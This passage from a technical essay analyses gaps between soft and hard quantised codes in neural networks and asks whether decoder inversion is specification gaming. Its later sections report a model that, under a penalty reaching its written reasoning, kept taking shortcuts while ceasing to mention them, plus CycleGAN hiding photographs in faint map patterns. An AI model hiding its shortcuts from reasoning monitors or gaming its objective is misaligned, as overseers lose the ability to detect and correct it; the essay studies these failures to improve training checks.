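The ceiling does help explain another test, in which Mahaut and colleagues reduced each message to the position of its largest number and accuracy again fell drastically. A large loss was unavoidable whatever the agents had learned. With 16 numbers, this leaves 16 codes, so the receiver can find at most 16 of the 64 pictures, or 25%. With 64 numbers, the ceiling is about 64%, because the sender does not know the other candidates and some will share a code.

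Mahaut and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the messages, which reduced accuracy by 22%. With a threshold of 0.5, each rounding cell is half a unit wide, so noise this small rarely moves a value into another cell unless the value lies close to the threshold. The receivers evidently relied on differences far too small to survive rounding.

Retraining a receiver on the rounded messages would show how much information they still contain. The rounding test does not show this, because its receivers had not been trained on such messages. The researchers did a similar retraining with continuous messages. They froze the trained senders and trained new receivers, built on other image networks, on the senders' messages. These receivers reached 94% to 97% on average. Nobody repeated this with rounded messages, so it is unknown whether the senders' rounded codes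 could be useful.

For comparison, the researchers used the Gumbel-softmax to train agents to send one of 256 symbols. Each symbol carries at most 8 bits, which limits accuracy to about 89%. Pairs with the same image network reached 78.2%, pairs with different ones 71.1%, and a group of all seven 62.4%. With 8,192 symbols, the group reached 78.5%. Discrete training was therefore less accurate than using continuous messages, but far more accurate than rounding continuous messages after training.

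### A gap without inversion

Hard codes can perform worse than soft ones even if no decoder has recovered hidden values, as in differentiable logic gate networks. The finished networks consist entirely of simple gates such as AND and OR, which makes them very fast. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, built one that classifies a handwritten digit in 6.48 nanoseconds on a programmable chip, with 99.38% accuracy.

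Each unit takes two values from the previous layer, usually from units chosen at random before training. There are 16 possible gates with two binary inputs. During training, a unit gives each gate a weight and outputs the weighted average of their results, with smooth formulas in place of the gates. AND, for example, becomes the product of the two inputs. If a unit has a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0, it outputs

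0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4.

After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, so this unit becomes an AND gate and outputs 0. The last layer has a group of units for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most ones.

The choice of gate is discrete, but it is part of the network and the same for every picture, so it cannot carry hidden information about a particular picture. Kim attributes the gap to hedging, in which a unit lowers the training loss by blending gates that don't work well individually. The conference summary of *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* compares this to a painter who practises with blended colours and then has to use a single one.

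*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* proves by construction that such a gap can arise without any hidden information. Suppose the right answer is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the inputs don't help predict which, so the best prediction for every input is 0.64. The network has 1,000 units, each with a weight of 0.99 on a gate that always outputs 0 and 0.01 on one that always outputs 1, and it multiplies the sum of their outputs by 0.064. The soft sum is 10, so the prediction is 0.64, with a mean squared error of 0.23. With hard gates, every unit outputs 0, so the prediction is 0 and the error rises to 0.64.

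These units carry no information about the input, yet the gap is 0.41. Every unit puts 99% of its weight on one gate, so concentrated weights do not guarantee a small gap. A discrete network in which exactly ten units output 1 would match the soft network, but choosing the heaviest gate in each unit does not produce that network.

In real logic gate networks, soft units also pass fractional values to later layers, so a leak between layers is possible. We can't tell from the gap alone how much each cause contributes.

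### How large the gaps are and what reduces them

In tests by Yousefi and colleagues, the final gap on new data ranged from 0.14 to 1.31 points across eight image datasets and was 0.17 points for handwritten digits. During training on photographs, the gap was larger in deeper networks. In the standard 12-layer network, 49.81% of the units still had gate weights about as evenly spread as before training.

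Their remedy adds Gumbel noise to the gate scores, uses only the gate with the highest noisy score in the forward pass, and computes the gradient from the soft mixture. This reduced the gap by 98% and left no units whose weights looked untrained. They argue that it works because the noise makes the loss change more smoothly with the weights, so switching to hard gates does less damage.

Kim disputes this explanation and tested noise and hard gates separately. The table gives the gap in percentage points for six-layer networks trained on black-and-white digits at a temperature of 2.

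| Forward pass | Largest gap, no noise | Final gap, no noise | Largest gap, with noise | Final gap, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | 24 | 0.6 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Single gate | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Noise made the gap larger for mixtures, while a single gate almost eliminated it with or without noise. This supports Kim's view that the hard forward pass is what matters. But in his results for photographs, at the same temperature and depth, noise reduced the largest gap for mixtures from 9 points to 0.4. Noise alone also helped in Yousefi and colleagues' experiments on photographs. Noise may therefore reduce hedging on some data, but only the hard forward pass prevents it by construction.

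Kim also separates the gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture of gates with one gate, and the computation gap comes from replacing that gate's smooth formula with real logic. If both inputs are grey pixels of 0.6, the smooth AND gives 0.36, which no logic gate can output. Networks with a single gate in the forward pass still had a gap of about 0.2 points on grey digits, all of it from computation. With black and white pixels, the formulas match the gates exactly, so there is no computation gap.

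The sign of the gap also matters. On black-and-white digits, Kim's networks trained with noise, single gates and a temperature of 0.1 or less scored 39 to 59 points lower under training conditions than with noise-free hard gates. This was a training failure, because the low temperature concentrated the gradient on whichever gate the noise selected. Kim's remedy, CAGE, keeps the temperature high in the backward pass until the units become confident.

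Mommen and colleagues also train the connections between units, and use hard choices for both gates and connections in the forward pass. The gap between soft and hard accuracy shrank when they removed constant-output gates from every layer but the last, and when they made the layers wider. In networks of six-input lookup tables, which they hardened gradually, the gap grew as depth increased from three to six layers, because hard accuracy fell while soft accuracy stayed stable. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) traces discretisation errors to how logic gate networks represent the choice of gate, and proposes a representation with fewer parameters.

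Yousefi and colleagues point out that a finished logic gate network cannot be retrained to close the gap, because its gates have no adjustable parameters. Step 6 is therefore impossible once the whole network has been hardened. Wang, Mao and colleagues instead harden the convolutional layers one at a time during training, starting with the first, so that later layers can adapt to binary inputs.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* compares several hardening schedules on photographs. For one small network, hardening everything at step 400,000 of 600,000 gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for hardening at the end. Hardening layer by layer gave 64.1% if the search for new connections continued afterwards and 66.0% if it stopped. Training with hard gates earlier seems to help more than hardening them in a careful order.

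### Why a small gap is not enough

The same comparison included CAGE, which keeps the gap at or near zero. On the small network, CAGE scored 63.3%, while ordinary soft training with hardening at the end scored 64.6%. On a larger network, CAGE was about half a point better. A network with no gap can thus be worse than one that loses accuracy when hardened, because the gap measures only the change in accuracy at hardening.

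*Task-Aware Discretization* distinguishes the gap between the soft and hard networks' errors from the hard network's distance to the best possible discrete network. In an invented example, a soft network and its hard version both have an error of 0.40, while the best possible discrete network has an error of 0.25. The gap is 0, but the hard network's error is still 0.15 higher than necessary.

A small gap also means little if the finished model still uses soft concept values, as many concept bottleneck models do. Such a model needs to be tested with rounded concepts, even if nobody intends to deploy it that way, and with concepts that a person has corrected. Training on shuffled concept labels is another check.

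### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Soft error falls while hard error stalls or rises | Inversion, hedging, or a decoder unused to hard codes | Compare the training error with the floor |
| Training error is below the floor | More information reaches the decoder than the code allows | Exchange soft values within a cell to find the symbols responsible |
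| Large gap, but training error is above the floor | A partial leak, or a decoder unused to hard codes | Calculate the floor from the hard codes in use, then retrain the decoder |
| Output changes when values move within a cell | The decoder reads differences that rounding removes | Measure how much accuracy hard codes cost |
| All values lie near one level | The encoder relies on a steep decoder | Measure the decoder's slope and count the hard codes in use |
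| Values crowd around a midpoint | A leak that needs no steep decoder | Retrain the decoder on hard codes |
| Retrained decoder does no better than a constant answer | The hard codes carry almost no useful information | Retrain the encoder with hard codes or noise, then repeat the checks |
| Large gap in a network that chooses between gates | Hedging | Train with a single gate in the forward pass |
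| Hard codes do much better than training codes | Noise disrupts training | Raise the temperature of the gradient and train again |
| No gap, but poor results | The decoder ignores the code, or training failed | Exchange whole codes between examples and see whether the output changes |
| No gap in a model that stays soft in use | The comparison contains no hard codes | Round the codes, then correct some by hand |

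## Is this specification gaming?

Specification gaming is a term from AI safety research. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to flip the block over, which raised the underside without any stacking.

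With a soft quantiser, the literal objective is the loss computed from soft codes, and the intended outcome is a network that does its task through a finite code. A decoder that inverts the soft quantiser lowers the loss without producing such a network. In the earlier example with y = 0.1x, the training loss falls to zero while the hard code carries no information.

### Arguments for the label

The designer of a soft bottleneck expects the decoder to treat 0.011 and 0.041 as slightly inaccurate versions of 0, but the loss doesn't require this. The decoder can therefore invert the soft quantisation while the training curve looks excellent, as the Lego arm's reward presumably did.

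Training also moves towards the failure. In the same example, as training raises the simple decoder's multiplier a, the error in training falls and the error with hard codes rises:

| Multiplier a | Error in training | Error with hard codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 41 | 0.083 | 0.396 |
| 77 | 0.015 | 0.554 |

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk used a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They attribute this to a failure of abstraction, since the designer had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. Similarly, a soft quantiser simulates rounding, and its designer wrongly assumes that it destroys information as real rounding does. If the sliding robot counts as specification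 gaming, a decoder that inverts the soft quantiser probably should too.

Another of their examples is reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. In the game Coast Runners, an agent steering a boat was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the race track, and it learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Designers add soft quantisation for a similar reason, to give the encoder a gradient, and it too changes which solution scores best.

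Shaping rewards need not have this effect. Krakovna and colleagues note that they can change the best strategy if they are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward adds points for progress and subtracts the same number when that progress is lost, so a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing, ignoring the discounting of later rewards. The straight-through estimator has a similar advantage because it changes the gradient but not the loss of any given network. The best network with hard codes therefore remains the best, although training may not find it.

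### Arguments against it

A compressor's decoder differs from the agents Krakovna and colleagues write about, but this is a fairly weak objection to calling its behaviour specification gaming, because the definition requires only behaviour that meets the objective. Those agents act in an environment, whereas the decoder takes no actions and has no plan. It fits a function to data, and the inverse of the soft quantiser is the function that fits best. The Lego arm did not need a plan either, and both systems ended up with parameters that scored well.

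A better objection is that the designer described the goal correctly. The height of a block's underside is a poor description of stacking, however accurately it is measured, but the compressor's designer does want to minimise the loss R + λD, computed with hard codes. The mistake is in the quantiser, which behaves differently during training.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments for agents, each with a performance function that the agent cannot see and that measures whether it behaves as intended. A problem is one of specification if this function differs from the reward, and one of robustness if the two agree but the agent still fails. For a compressor, the loss with hard codes serves as a performance function. It differs from the training loss, so inversion counts as a specification problem.

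Leike and colleagues list distributional shift, a change between the conditions of training and use, among the robustness problems. A decoder that trains on soft codes and then receives hard ones has undergone such a shift. This description suits the encoder y = 0.475 + 0.05x, because retraining its decoder on hard codes repairs the network, but not y = 0.1x, where the encoder has learned to produce outputs that carry no information after rounding.

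People can exploit, or fall victim to, an approximation they know about, so a designer's knowing that the soft quantiser was only approximate doesn't rule out specification gaming. Theis and colleagues warned of inversion in 2017, so a designer who uses soft quantisation today has little reason to be surprised by the result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes a common answer to goals that are hard to state, which is to learn an approximation of the true reward. People who do this know from the start that the learned reward is not the true one, but the paper warns that optimising it can still be dangerous because it may not account for side effects.

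Some engineers may prefer to call inversion a surrogate mismatch, where a surrogate is a quantity that training minimises in place of the one that matters. The term doesn't imply cunning, but it also covers harmless cases. For example, under uniform noise, the best decoder for y = 0.1x does slightly worse with hard codes than in training, but no worse than a decoder that ignores the code, so learning to use the noisy values does no harm. The inverting decoder, by contrast, gets worse with hard codes as its training performance improves.

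Inversion therefore fits the broad definition, and the simulator bug is the most similar example. Surrogate mismatch makes inversion possible, and specification gaming occurs when training exploits that mismatch. Logic gate networks that mix several gates are harder to classify. They hide no information about the input, but they lower the loss by using mixtures that the finished network cannot contain.

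Whether this is specification gaming also depends on what the designer wanted. SoftVQ-VAE deliberately passes a weighted average of code vectors to its decoder, so a decoder that uses fine differences in that average is working as intended. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and write that they have no objective way to distinguish the two.

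### What depends on the name

The same remedies apply whether the problem is called a mismatch or specification gaming, but people are likely to try different ones first. Someone who sees a mismatch will probably try to reduce it by raising the hardness α. This makes most inverses harder to learn but barely affects the midpoint encoder, so a closer approximation to hard quantisation can still fail. If they see gaming instead, they will look for a way to stop the decoder from undoing the quantisation, by using hard codes or adding noise.

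Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. This implies that a smaller decoder or a shorter training run can reduce gaming of a bottleneck but doesn't fix its cause. They also note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one misses. A soft bottleneck that seemed to hold with a small decoder therefore needs testing again with a larger one.

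Calling inversion specification gaming can also wrongly suggest that the decoder has a general tendency to game tasks. *Why do models task game* examines language models that game coding tasks, chiefly DeepSeek v4 Pro. It considers whether a general propensity to bluff could explain why rates of bad behaviour correlate across tasks, though it allows for another common cause, such as the priorities of the company that built the model. That question makes sense for a model that does many kinds of work, but a compressor's decoder does only one. Inversion is therefore evidence about what optimisation does with a loophole, not about a disposition that might show up elsewhere.

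### An image translator that hid photographs in maps

The two networks in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, which turned aerial photographs into street maps and back by way of a faint hidden pattern, are closer to inversion than the Lego arm is. They trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, without any information about which map belonged to which photograph. The loss had two parts. Two further networks, the discriminators, judged whether each translated image looked like a real example of its kind. The cyclic consistency loss measured how much an image had changed after translation in both directions:

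|GFx − x| + |FGy − y|.

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, F turns photographs into maps, and G turns maps into photographs. F was supposed to record the photograph's content in the visible features of the map.

One photograph that the networks had not seen in training showed black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in the restored photograph. To find out where the map stored them, the researchers added random noise to maps and measured how much the restored photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the photographs almost as much as any noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression of the map also destroyed the restoration. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect. Most of the hidden information was therefore in fine, low-contrast detail.

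In another test, the researchers made two edited photographs, each with a tree added at a different place in a grass field, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the restored photograph contained both trees. The hidden pattern was therefore a fairly orderly code in which separate features could be added together.

"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" also describes a search for small changes to a map that would make G produce a chosen photograph. The search succeeded with virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original to the eye. The necessary change became smaller as training went on, which indicates that G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while F learned to write them. A decoder that inverts a soft quantiser must likewise respond steeply to small differences, and in both cases preserving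 more detail lowers the loss.

But the map translator used the same networks after training as during it, with no stand-in for a later component. The hidden code therefore kept working, and a comparison of training with use would have shown no gap. F also had to write the message into the map, whereas a soft quantiser lets fine differences in the encoder's output through automatically.

The intended limits also differ. An ordinary colour image has 24 bits per pixel whether it shows a map or a landscape, so the design did not restrict the amount of information. The designers wanted the image to carry only the kind of information that a map shows. The translator is a clearer case of specification gaming than inversion because its objective was incomplete even when applied to the finished system. The researchers write that the model learns to "cheat", in quotation marks.

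They propose giving the map an additional channel in which F could store the extra information openly, which would reduce the training pressure to hide it, but they leave testing this to future work. Espinosa Zarlenga's unnamed numbers beside the named concepts follow the same idea.

### Constraints by construction, by penalty and by approximation

How far a constraint survives training depends on how the designer enforces it.

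A constraint holds by construction if no setting of the network's parameters can break it. Hard quantisation limits the number of bits in this way, so better optimisation does not weaken the limit. The guarantee covers only what the designer has built in, and bugs such as sharing one random number among all coefficients can break it.

A constraint holds by penalty if breaking it raises the loss. Suppose training minimises

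T + μP,

where T is the task loss, P is the penalty and μ is the penalty's weight, and neither T nor P can be negative. An honest network has P = 0 and a task loss of T₀. Any network with the same or a lower total loss then satisfies T + μP ≤ T₀, and therefore

P ≤ T₀/μ.

If the honest task loss is 0.7 and the penalty weight is 10, successful training cannot end with a penalty above 0.07. A larger weight lowers this limit, but the network will still break the constraint a little wherever doing so reduces the task loss by more than it increases the weighted penalty.

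The limit also applies only to what P measures, so a large leak can incur a very small penalty. The discriminators measured how much an image looked like a map, which the hidden pattern barely affected. Similarly, the difference between concept probabilities of 0.92 and 0.93 can carry a whole bit about the label while adding almost nothing to the concept loss.

A constraint holds by approximation if training replaces it with a function that behaves similarly. For y = 0.1x and α = 5, every soft value lies within 0.023 of its hard code, which seems close. Suppose the decoder's slope is at most K. Replacing soft codes with hard ones then changes its output by at most

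K × 0.023.

For a decoder with a slope of 1, the bound is negligible. The inverting decoder's slope of up to 148 raises it to 3.4, which is more than the range of x. The approximation is good for a decoder chosen in advance, but training tends to produce one for which it is bad. More thorough optimisation can therefore weaken the constraint, unless something limits the slope.

The table sorts some of the methods from earlier sections in this way.

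| Method | Enforcement during training | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to L levels with a copied gradient | Construction | At most log₂ L bits per symbol |
| Independent uniform noise of width 1, outputs within a range of width w | Construction | At most log₂(1 + w) bits per coefficient |
| The same noise with a price on bits but no fixed range | Construction and penalty | No more information than the average rate, which can rise if the gain is worth the price |
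| Concept loss on soft concepts | Penalty | Accurate concepts if the weight is high enough, but no limit on extra information |
| Soft rounding without noise | Approximation | No limit on information |
| Annealing with a final switch to hard codes | Approximation, then construction | A limit on the bits only after the switch |

Many designs combine several kinds of enforcement. For instance, a hard concept model limits the number of bits by construction but uses only a penalty to tie each bit to its name.

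### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Training can also differ from its design by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A penalty for taking shortcuts unintentionally reached this written reasoning, so the model could lower the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

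*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

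If the typical features track the number of shortcuts, these figures work out to roughly 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

By this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

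In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, though the comparison covers only two runs.

In Google's run, the penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts without stopping it from taking them. This mechanism differs from inversion because the run had no soft stand-in for a discrete operation, and no decoder recovered a value it was not meant to have. The more general lesson for a discrete bottleneck is to check what training actually enforces. A design document may specify a finite code, or a penalty on actions alone, while the program does something else and the measured quantity improves.

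Google had reasons to keep such penalties away from the reasoning. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that a model needs its written reasoning to solve difficult tasks, so the reasoning must contain relevant information, which people can use to monitor the model. They add that this argument does not establish that people can understand the information. Similarly, making codes discrete does not establish that people can understand them.

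Google was not the only company to have this accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of its kind there. A few spot checks can easily miss an error this rare, since a check of ten random episodes has a 43% chance of finding nothing. It is safer for the program to record the text each reward or penalty is computed from, and to stop the run if that text includes the reasoning. For a discrete bottleneck, the equivalent is an automatic test at the decoder's input that stops training when a value is not one of the permitted levels.
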